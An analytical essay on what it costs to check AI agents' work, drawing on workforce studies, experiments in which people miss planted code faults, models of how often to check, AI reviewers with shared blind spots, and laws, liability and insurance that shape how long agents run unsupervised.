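Checking an agent's work can cost far more than the work itself. An agent's price covers its computing, but the buyer also pays someone to check the result. At Anthropic, an engineer who tried to read everything their agents write in a week would need about 424 hours.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

That figure comes from Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The study found that by August, employees' interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. With a 40-hour week, that is 240 agent hours per employee, equivalent to more than one agent running day and night. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to PyTorchKR, a Korean programmers' forum that summarised the study's methods.

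These totals include the work of any helpers an agent starts, so they are a poor measure of how long a single agent ran. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. If people had always answered immediately, the sessions would have taken a fifth as long.

It isn't clear how much this waiting costs. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent uses hardly any computing power, and Anthropic doesn't charge Managed Agents customers for idle time. The interruptions may be a bigger problem than the delay. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones.

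At 250 words a minute, a week of agent output would take 12 hours to read in marketing, 26 in the legal and policy departments, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. The about 8.5 million tokens that an engineer's agents write in a week would cost about $170 at Opus 5.5's price, excluding the cost of the text they read. Paying someone $100 an hour to read what the agents wrote would cost $42,400.

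Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of it is probably drafts and notes that the agent later replaced. But people check code much more slowly than they read prose. The 424 hours is therefore a poor estimate of how long proper checking would take, though it shows that engineers have to choose what to look at.

The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents, or "meta-work", also rose from 10% to 22%, and Hochstein notes that it reached 29% among infrastructure staff. Meta-work includes writing reusable instructions for agents, planning and reviewing other agents' work, and building dashboards to monitor them. An automated classifier identified meta-work from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. The figures are shares of sessions, so they don't show how much of the working week employees spent managing agents.

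The study's six-to-one ratio leaves out fully autonomous agents, as 华尔街见闻 notes, and this is its biggest omission for the question of long runs. Anthropic also published only totals and charts, so outsiders can't check the results, and few companies use agents as heavily as Anthropic does.

Wilmers and colleagues tested whether agents' code was worse than code the same person had written by hand in the same month and folder. They found no difference in how often people later deleted or reversed it. But people had presumably reviewed much of the agents' code before adding it, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if they stopped reviewing.

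### How often is a check worth its cost?

Suppose an agent is rewriting the invoicing program and occasionally makes a mistake that spoils everything it does afterwards. These mistakes happen at a rate of r per hour. Nobody notices one until the next check, which costs k, and the agent then has to redo the spoiled work. An hour of good work is worth v.

If someone checks every T hours, the checks cost k/T per hour of agent time. A mistake happens, on average, halfway between two checks, so it wastes about T/2 hours of work. The total cost per hour is therefore roughly

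k/T + rvT/2

Checking more often raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2k/(rv))

Suppose a check costs $50 and an hour of good work is worth $100. An agent that makes one such mistake every 20 hours should run for about 4.5 hours between checks. An agent that makes one every 2,000 hours, a hundredth as often, should run for about 45 hours, only ten times as long.

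The prices and failure rates in this example are made up, so it can't predict how long real runs will be, but it is useful for comparing the cost of different intervals between checks. The table shows the combined cost of checks and wasted work, calculated exactly because the simple formula overstates the waste in long runs.

| Hours between checks | Cost per hour, one mistake every 20 hours | Cost per hour, one mistake every 2,000 hours |
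|---|---|---|
| 1 | $52.46 | $50.02 |
| 4.5 | $21.56 | $11.22 |
| 8 | $23.83 | $6.45 |
| 24 | $43.85 | $2.68 |
| 45 | $61.35 | $2.23 |
| 72 | $73.68 | $2.47 |

A three-day run with the less reliable agent would waste nearly three quarters of its value. The more reliable agent can reasonably run for three days, but a company that already checks its work daily would gain very little by waiting longer. Checking every 45 hours instead of every 24 saves only 45 cents an hour on work worth $100 an hour.

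John W. Young derived the same square-root rule in 1974 to decide how often a long computation should save its progress. The mathematics is the same because each failure loses half an interval of work on average. A computer that crashes loses the work it has done since the last save, and the invoicing company loses the work its agent does between a mistake and the next check.

Some mistakes also do damage that nobody can undo. Suppose the agent is sending out invoices, and every hour of wrong ones costs the company $900 in lost customers on top of the wasted work. The best interval between checks for the less reliable agent then drops from 4.5 hours to 1.4. If all the damage happens at once, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database, later checks can't prevent it, however frequent. Someone has to approve that action beforehand, though the agent could still work alone for hours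 on everything else.

Automatic tests have the opposite effect. If tests run every few minutes and catch 90% of the mistakes, the less reliable agent makes one undetected mistake every 200 hours, and the best interval between human checks rises to about 14 hours. Tests that caught 99% would raise it to 45 hours with the same model.

The rule also assumes that a check costs the same however much work it covers. A cost that grew in proportion to the work wouldn't change the best interval, because the company would pay the same total however often it checked. But a long piece of work can be disproportionately hard to check, since each change may affect many others. Suppose a check costs $50 plus 50 cents times the square of the number of hours since the last one. A hundredfold gain in reliability then raises the best interval only from about 4.1 hours to 9.8. As long as the company kept checking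 everything, no further gain would raise the best interval past ten hours.

Even the less reliable agent's 4.5-hour interval is far longer than the typical turn of about a minute. One reason is that people often stop an agent for reasons other than finding mistakes, such as to answer a question or because they changed their minds. A glance at the screen also costs very little for someone already at the desk. If a glance costs 50 cents and the agent goes wrong once an hour, the best interval between checks is six minutes.

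### When it pays to skip the check

Expensive checks can also lead a company to stop checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that companies will often profit from stopping, because they keep the savings while others bear part of the harm.

Suppose a check costs $50 and catches every mistake. One job in ten contains a mistake that does $1,000 of damage, $300 to the company and $700 to its customers. The check prevents an average of $100 of damage per job, so it is worth doing when everyone's losses are counted. But the company would bear only $30 of that damage, so it saves money by skipping the check. Costly checking can therefore make unsupervised runs longer or shorter, depending on who pays for the mistakes.

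In Catalini and colleagues' model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making it cheaper for AI to do a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on people's time and experience. The range of tasks that AI can do cheaply but people can't afford to check therefore keeps growing. Catalini and colleagues think chat, images and short pieces of code became popular first because a person can check them in seconds.

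They also expect good checkers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI now takes over. Anthropic's hiring is consistent with this. The junior share of its new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But Anthropic is only one company, and an unusual one, and the effect on the supply of experts would take years to appear.

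Catalini and colleagues assume that checking will continue to depend on people's time, which is the weakest part of their argument. Software checked every step of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and tests already do much of the checking in programming. They also recommend that companies invest in better ways to check results, which would reduce the problem they describe. Their argument is strongest for work where only an experienced person can tell whether the result is good.

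*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker's gain or loss from delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing. Two workers whose skills differ only slightly can therefore work in completely different ways.

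In a simplified example with made-up numbers, an agent gets 35% of cases wrong, checking a case takes effort worth $10 to the worker, and each mistake that gets through costs the worker $40 in blame and rework. A worker whose checks catch 70% of mistakes saves an average of 0.35 × 0.70 × $40 = $9.80 per check, which is less than the $10 of effort, so checking isn't worth it. A worker who catches 73% saves an average of $10.22 per check, and so checks every case.

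If a new model gets only 20% of cases wrong, the better worker's check saves just $5.84, so that worker stops checking too. The share of cases that go out with a mistake then rises from about 9% with the old model and checks to 20% with the new model and no checks. If each mistake costs the employer $200, the employer would much prefer the worker to keep checking. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that better AI can make some workers' output less valuable to their employer, even when everyone acts rationally.

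Under the square-root rule, runs should lengthen gradually as agents improve, but in Huang and colleagues' model some people suddenly stop checking. The rule describes someone who bears all the losses from an agent's mistakes, such as the owner of a small firm. The model is probably closer to life in a large company, where the person who checks the work rarely bears those losses.

### People check, but they miss things

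Both the square-root rule and the damage example assume that a check finds whatever is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each did six short programming tasks with an agent and was told that passing the supplied tests didn't guarantee correct code. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted a fault that those tests didn't catch.

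One task was to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, since the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with hidden faults:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
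| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways, which makes 28 in total, or 39%. They checked nearly every time, but often ran a test that couldn't have revealed the problem. In five cases, they had the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

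In 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix the fault, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Finding a fault also took time. Tasks in which people fixed the hidden fault lasted 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the rest, though people must have spent some of the extra time making the repair.

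Imperfect checks change the best interval considerably. Suppose each check has a chance q of finding a mistake. A mistake then survives, on average, until 1/q checks have taken place, and the best interval becomes

T = √(k / (rv(1/q − ½)))

With q at 39%, the less reliable agent's best interval between checks shrinks from 4.5 hours to about 2.2, and the total cost of checks and wasted work roughly doubles. These figures may be optimistic because they assume each check has an independent chance of catching a fault. A person who misses a fault once will probably miss it again at the next check.

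The 39% shouldn't be taken as a general rate, though. Results ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the charges task. The tasks were short, the faults were planted, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. Participants also improved with practice, fixing 28% of hidden faults in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results.

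Attention may fade quickly when the agent does well. People who had just seen it fail visibly fixed 12 of the next 24 hidden faults, while those who had a correct task in between fixed only one of 11. The second group had just six people, so the result is tentative. If it holds up, a person who checks a very reliable agent every few days might be poorly prepared for its rare failures.

Interviews with working programmers suggest that the effort of checking an agent's work affects which tasks they give it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 frequent users of coding agents. These users rarely watched an agent work. They did most of their oversight before it started, when they set limits and agreed a plan, or after it finished, when they reviewed the result. They also split large jobs into small pieces, partly because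 small pieces are easier to review and test.

Reviewing was slow partly because the programmers hadn't written the code. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Whenever they asked an agent to correct something, they also felt they had to review the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts.

To save time, people checking an agent's work took shortcuts. Some judged the plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Others skimmed the output for anything odd. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to trust the agent, even though that was when they were least able to spot a mistake.

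How carefully the programmers checked an agent's code depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line for important systems, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. This suggests that long unsupervised runs will appear first in work where mistakes hardly matter.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now, and 12 of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The tasks were also small, so people had little need to watch an agent as it worked. Someone who hands over a two-day job might behave quite differently.

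### Could other AI systems do the checking?

AI can check AI's work. A reviewing agent can read the equivalent of 424 hours of text quickly and cheaply, and it doesn't become less thorough after a run of correct results. The Bun rewrite relied on reviewing agents, which caught serious memory errors. Anthropic's staff also have agents review one another's output, and one agent sorts other agents' requests for attention.

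How much an AI reviewer helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the agent it is checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to share blind spots, so agreement between them creates false confidence. A programmer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed. That is reasonable if the agents fail for unrelated reasons, but a misleading prompt may lead both to the same mistake.

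Suppose 5% of an agent's jobs contain a mistake, and each AI reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes it is able to see. The table compares reviewers that can see every mistake with reviewers that share the agent's blind spots for half of them:

| Number of AI reviewers | Jobs still wrong, no shared blind spots | Jobs still wrong, half of mistakes in shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
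| 1 | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 2.53% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 2.5% |

With shared blind spots, the first reviewer nearly halves the mistakes, and additional reviewers barely reduce them further. In the checking example, adding one reviewer would lengthen the less reliable agent's best interval between checks from 4.5 hours to 14 without shared blind spots, but only to about six with them.

Nobody knows the overlap for most kinds of work, and it probably varies a lot. A memory error is visible in the code, so a second agent has a good chance of finding it. But a program that ignores refunds may look correct to a reviewer who doesn't know what the customer asked for. Giving the reviewer the original requirements should help, but only if they include everything that matters. Using a model from a different company may also reduce the overlap.

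The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives a little evidence about weak forms of AI review. In 23 of the tasks with hidden faults, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its code. They fixed the fault in at most two of those tasks. But the researchers controlled the agent to plant the faults, so this is better evidence about vague requests than about what a strong independent reviewer could find.

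Anthropic's experience suggests that AI review can let people oversee much more agent work with limited attention. In March, its agents, including the autonomous ones, together worked more hours than its employees for the first time. By August, the interactive agents alone worked six times as many hours as employees. The share of sessions spent managing agents only about doubled over the period of the study, so each hour of agent work probably gets much less human attention now. The code comparison shows no sign that quality has suffered, at least in ways that lead to code being deleted or reversed.

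Still, people remained the bottleneck even at Anthropic, which has a strong incentive to automate checking and doesn't pay the prices its customers pay for its models. Some of the waiting is for things an AI reviewer can't supply, such as a password or a decision about what the company wants. The reviewer could reduce the rest by passing on only the questions that need a person. Agents could then work longer between human checks, but the company would still need a way to find out whether the reviewer was missing problems, such as having an engineer inspect a random sample of the jobs it approved.

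## Do law and liability require a person to check?

Law and liability do not require a person to check most work. A company whose agent rewrites its invoicing program, for example, can usually decide how often someone looks at the work. Where the law does require a person, that person must usually be able to stop the system or must approve the result. Neither requirement limits how long the agent can work before that.

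An unsupervised run can be illegal where rules require human oversight. Liability for harm only makes such a run more expensive, as do contracts and insurance policies that don't cover it.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has an oversight rule that covers many industries, but it doesn't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, override its output and stop it safely. The amount of oversight should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

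Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exemptions for police and border control. The drafters evidently chose not to require a check on every decision for other kinds of system.

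How the rule applies to a long run is less clear, and may depend more on when the agent's decisions take effect than on how long it works. Suppose the invoicing company has an agent screen 3,000 job applications over a weekend. If the agent saves its recommendations until Monday, a manager can correct them before they affect anyone. If it emails rejections as it goes, hundreds of decisions will have taken effect before the manager returns, and a regulator might well say that nobody was effectively overseeing it.

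High-risk uses include recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement and border control, according to the law firm Cobalt. The duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, machinery and vehicles, they start on 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU set these later dates, in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, because the technical standards and official guidelines weren't ready. Article 14 therefore can't be why people supervised their agents in 2026, except at companies that were preparing early.

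The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, like the refusal of a loan. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly agrees. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human look at the case.

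A person's token signature on an automated decision may not be enough to satisfy the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score can count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But the GDPR governs who makes the decision, so an agent could still spend two days gathering evidence before a loan officer decides.

Some professions also require a person to take responsibility at the end. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries into its contents. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The certification rule would allow an agent to do three days of research first, but the lawyer would then have to check enough of it to sign honestly. Auditing is stricter because the partner in charge must supervise the work as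 well as review it.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Medicine has some of the tightest rules. State and federal laws technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waives its own rules for particular companies during limited trials. In October 2026, one of these companies, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot in which AI diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams and gels from an approved list.

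Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. The table combines the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* with Nolla's account, reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Reviews per 1,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before it goes out | 2,000 |
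| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 1,000 |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month | 100, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a person |

The state and the company both describe two physicians in the first stage and a monthly sample in the third, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician and a weekly sample. To move up a stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious harm to patients, and written approval from the state.

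By the third stage the AI prescribes without supervision in nearly every case, but it doesn't run for longer than before. A patient fills in a questionnaire, scans their face and gets a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. Dropping the approval step gets the cream to patients sooner and lets physicians serve many more of them, but it creates no demand for an AI that can work for days.

The monthly sample is a fairly weak check. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong. The chance that a 10% sample misses all five is about 0.9⁵, or 59%. That may be acceptable for acne cream, especially since a physician also looks at every reported side effect. Utah says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and so far it has excluded controlled substances from every prescribing pilot. The company must report any critical failure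 within 24 hours and return to having physicians review everything.

Every prescription also carries the name of a licensed physician, even in the third stage, when that physician probably hasn't read it. The law can therefore hold a person responsible for an AI's work without requiring them to check it each time.

A pilot run by another company, Doctronic, shows how slowly supervision can loosen. Its AI has renewed existing prescriptions since October 2025. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a practitioner still had to authorise every request more than a year later. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that every refill needs a clinical reassessment because patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Board, 2026).

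Utah has also made it harder for Doctronic to reach the next stage. Doctronic originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250. With ten groups, that would be 2,500.

In November, Utah published a draft law that defines proper supervision more strictly. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a clinician would have to evaluate each output for the specific patient before it took effect, and have the authority to reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or letting the output go ahead unless someone objects wouldn't count. Neither would a review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time.

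Under that definition, only Nolla's first stage has meaningful human review. Systems without such review could operate only under temporary agreements with the state, which currently last at most three years, including extensions. Under those rules, a company could get permission to prescribe without prior review but couldn't count on keeping it.

Utah can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Associated Press reported in July, before Nolla's pilot began, that the FDA had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene in prescription refills.

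### Who pays for the harm

Companies have tried to avoid responsibility for what their software does. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal disagreed in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

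California has since ruled out a related defence by statute. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, added Civil Code section 1714.46. A company sued over harm from AI that it developed, modified or used can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

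Even with AB 316, someone suing a company over its agent's actions usually has to show that the company was careless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule as holding people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care".

Ordinary care doesn't always include a human check. American judges sometimes apply a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. It treats a company as negligent if it skips a precaution for which

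B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose, as before, that a $50 check catches every mistake and each mistake does $1,000 of damage. If one job in ten contains a mistake, skipping the check is negligent. If a better agent makes a mistake in only one job in a hundred, the check prevents just $10 of damage on average, and skipping it probably isn't negligent. The break-even point is one job in twenty.

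Liability makes companies consider the damage to their customers as well as to themselves. This gives them a reason to check unreliable agents and to stop checking once the agents are reliable enough. Judges rarely calculate exactly how reliable is enough, though, and a company would need good records to show how often its agent fails.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive puts more of the pressure on sellers. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation if a defective product injures them or damages their property, without proving that the maker was careless. The directive protects businesses much less, because it excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. If an agent corrupted the invoicing company's records, the company would have to rely on its contract or on other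 law. But makers of consumer agents might respond by making them ask for approval more often.

Liability can also reward more checking than a company would otherwise choose. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a bleed in a patient's brain:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
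| An AI had flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

In a second study, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A hospital that worries about lawsuits might therefore pay for the extra reading even if it rarely changes the diagnosis. The cases were made up, and an AI didn't act alone in any of them.

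Utah's draft law would give companies a more direct reason to keep a person involved. If a clinician acted on a wrong AI output, the law would presume that they acted properly unless something could reasonably have revealed the error. If the system acts before a clinician reviews its output, whoever controls it could face a malpractice claim as if they were a health care provider. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of several controllers, which could include the developer and perhaps a hospital that only configured the system.

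### Contracts and insurance

Software sellers commonly limit what a customer can recover to roughly what the customer paid over the past year. Suppose the invoicing company spends $360 on tokens for a sixty-hour job and buys nothing else that year, and the agent makes a mistake that costs $10,000 to fix. Under such a limit, the company could recover at most $360 and would have to pay at least $9,640 itself.

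Sellers can also require human review where the law doesn't. Anthropic's usage policy, as updated in September 2025, requires consumer services that give advice in fields such as law, health care and finance to have a qualified professional review the advice before it reaches the customer. That would rule out a fully automated legal adviser built on Claude, but not an agent that works on a case for a week before a lawyer reads the result.

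Utah doesn't let companies in its AI pilots shift the risk to patients. The state's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its user terms to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Before enrolling any patients, pilot companies must also have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or enough money to insure themselves.

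Ordinary business insurance may not provide that cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. These clauses may discourage a company from using agents at all. But they apply whether or not anyone was watching the AI, so adding a human reviewer wouldn't restore the cover.

Other insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla began offering one through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. Policies like these could affect supervision more directly. For example, an insurer could charge less if a person has to approve an agent's payments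 and deletions, while requiring no approval for anything else the agent does.

### How much does this limit long runs?

Law probably explains very little of why people keep stepping in. Most programming falls under no legal duty to supervise each step, yet programmers using coding agents typically step in after about a minute. If legal duties were the main reason for short runs, we would expect programmers to let agents run much longer.

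Law also seems not to be the main obstacle for companies that build agents. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, more builders named technical performance as their main difficulty than named compliance and user trust. But the survey wouldn't count companies that never built an agent because their lawyers advised against it.

Legal limits matter more when an agent's actions affect other people before anyone can review them. An agent could spend three days rewriting a separate copy of a company's invoicing program without affecting any customers. If it also sent out invoices, the company could be liable for any errors in them before anyone reviewed the code.

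A final check can still be a constraint if the agent produces a lot of work. A lawyer who has to check a 20-page brief before signing it can read it in about an hour. If an agent spends a week producing 3,000 pages, checking them could take the lawyer weeks, so the firm may prefer to give the agent smaller jobs.

### Could liability rules increase demand?

There is a good case that clear rules would lead companies to use more autonomous agents. Tanner quotes Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that hospitals are "deeply concerned" about using agents for high-risk work. Anderson points out that nobody knows what accuracy regulators will accept. State legislatures considered more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July. A hospital that knew exactly what it had to do and what it would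 owe if something went wrong might buy an agent it now avoids.

Governments can also create demand by paying for the work. Nonalgorithmic reports that a draft bill from Senator Cassidy would have Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own.

Insurance can help a buyer who could afford an agent's average cost but not its worst mistake. Suppose that letting an agent move a database unsupervised saves $200, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it causes a $100,000 loss that a person would have prevented. The expected loss is $100, so the unsupervised run is $100 cheaper on average. A small company might still refuse because it couldn't survive the loss. If an insurer took on the whole risk for $150, the company would save $50 and could leave the agent alone without risking that loss.

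An insurer needs evidence that failures are rare. If it has seen n similar runs without a failure, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. To cover a $100,000 loss for $150, it needs to show that the rate is below 0.15%, which would take 2,000 runs without a failure.

A company that handles short tasks could collect that evidence in a day, but collecting it for three-day runs would take about 16 years of agent time. Insurers could combine records from many customers, but database moves differ more from one another than acne prescriptions do. Insurance is therefore likely to make short unsupervised tasks easier to buy well before it does so for runs that last days.

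## Is long unsupervised use rare because people do not want it, or because something stops them?

Something does stop people, but the demand that appears when barriers are removed is mostly for runs of minutes or hours. After Anthropic let its coding agent work without asking permission at each step, engineers at one customer began leaving it to run overnight. There is no comparable evidence yet of hidden demand for runs that last several days.

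### Four explanations and what each predicts

Long unsupervised use may be rare because little work benefits from it, in which case there is no latent demand. Or buyers may want it but be stopped by the price, by rules that forbid it, or by doubt that agents would do the work well. They may also not yet have learned to hand over big jobs, or not yet have reorganised their work so that they can.

These explanations lead to different predictions about how long agents will run:

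| Main reason long runs are rare | If models improve | If prices fall | If rules loosen | If users gain experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little work benefits | Jobs finish sooner, and runs stay short | People run more agents, not longer ones | Little changes | People use agents more, but runs stay short |
| Lack of trust | Runs lengthen once people notice fewer mistakes | Little changes | Little changes | Runs lengthen if the agents prove reliable |
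| Price or rules | Little changes | Runs lengthen soon, mostly among people who pay by use | Runs lengthen in the work the rules covered | Little changes |
| Lack of practice or reorganisation | Little changes at first | Little changes at first | Little changes at first | Runs lengthen slowly, and faster where companies train people |

All four can be true at once for different buyers. Run length alone isn't enough to show which ones apply, because faster models finish the same work sooner, so runs may not get longer even when users trust agents with more.

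### Anthropic's "deployment overhang"

The longest Claude Code turns grew steadily longer, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic attributes this partly to growing trust and cites it as evidence that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's own staff stepped in less often, and Claude succeeded at more of their hardest tasks.

Anthropic also compares its records with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In those records, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

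That gap shrinks when both figures measure the same thing. Anthropic points out that five hours is how long a person would need, and that METR's tests involve no human interaction or real-world consequences. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, it would finish a five-hour task in one hour. A user who wants an 80% chance of success would also need to choose a shorter task. On METR's curve, with β at 1, that task would be a quarter as long, taking a person 75 minutes and the agent 15. The longest turns already lasted well over 15 minutes.

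The typical turn lasts 45 seconds, still far less than 15 minutes, so people may not be using all of an agent's ability. But many requests are small because the user's problem is small.

The steady growth could also have causes other than trust. People switch to a new model at different times, which smooths out any jump it causes, and Anthropic kept improving Claude Code itself. At the companies Jellyfish tracks, the longest turns did jump when Opus 4.7 came out in the spring and then fell back, a pattern that steadily growing trust wouldn't produce.

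Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as newer ones, but they may have been more inclined to do so from the start. Suppose 100 people try Claude Code, and 20 always turn on automatic approval while 80 never do. If all 20 are still using it after 750 sessions but only 30 of the 80 are, the share who approve automatically has risen from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

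People who reach 750 sessions are unusual. Anthropic's chart includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who got that far by mid-February had averaged about five sessions a day. But some of the rise is probably a real change in behaviour, since new users start with approvals switched on and have to find the setting that turns them off. A better test would follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

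Even a real overhang wouldn't show that people want longer runs. The invoicing company might be able to leave an agent working for three days, but it has only one invoicing program to rewrite.

### Laboratory staff as a preview

Employees of AI companies face few of these barriers. They don't pay for their use, they know the tools well, and their employers want them to use agents. Almost every OpenAI employee uses Codex each week, but only 17.3% of people who use OpenAI's products at other organisations had used it in the previous four weeks. Johnston and colleagues argue that if use depended only on the model's ability, people would use agents in similar ways wherever the same model was available.

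Codex use by OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters is some evidence that practice matters. Codex produced almost none of their AI output in January, about 20% by early April, and about 75% within another month. Their use was free throughout, so price can't explain the change. The increase coincided with a company-wide effort that included training sessions, but the tools were also improving.

These employees face so few barriers that any strong demand for long unsupervised runs should appear among them. The published figures mostly show people running several agents at once and returning to them often. But the figures leave out agents that start without a person, which Anthropic says account for a substantial share of Claude Code activity.

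Staff at AI labs may also do work that outside buyers wouldn't pay for. In a 2025 Anthropic survey, the company's engineers and researchers said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Some of that work may have been valuable but previously too expensive, and some may not have been worth paying market prices for. Much of their work is also programming and research, where software can test many of the results.

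Following the same employees over time gives slightly better evidence. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 Anthropic engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't, and found that the adopters added much more code afterwards. But the engineers chose when to start, perhaps as they took on a project that suited agents. The increase in code also doesn't show that any agent ran for longer.

### What Claude users expect and hope for

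In April 2026, Anthropic launched its Economic Index Survey, which asks Claude users about AI and their work. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions from May and June.

Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own, and what share it could do in 12 months. Nearly six in ten gave a higher share for the later date, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and someone who thinks it could do most of their tasks may not want to hand them over, or may plan to hand them over one at a time.

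People with at least 15 years' experience put AI's current share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and an understanding of the situation. An agent working alone for days needs both, because nobody is available to answer its questions.

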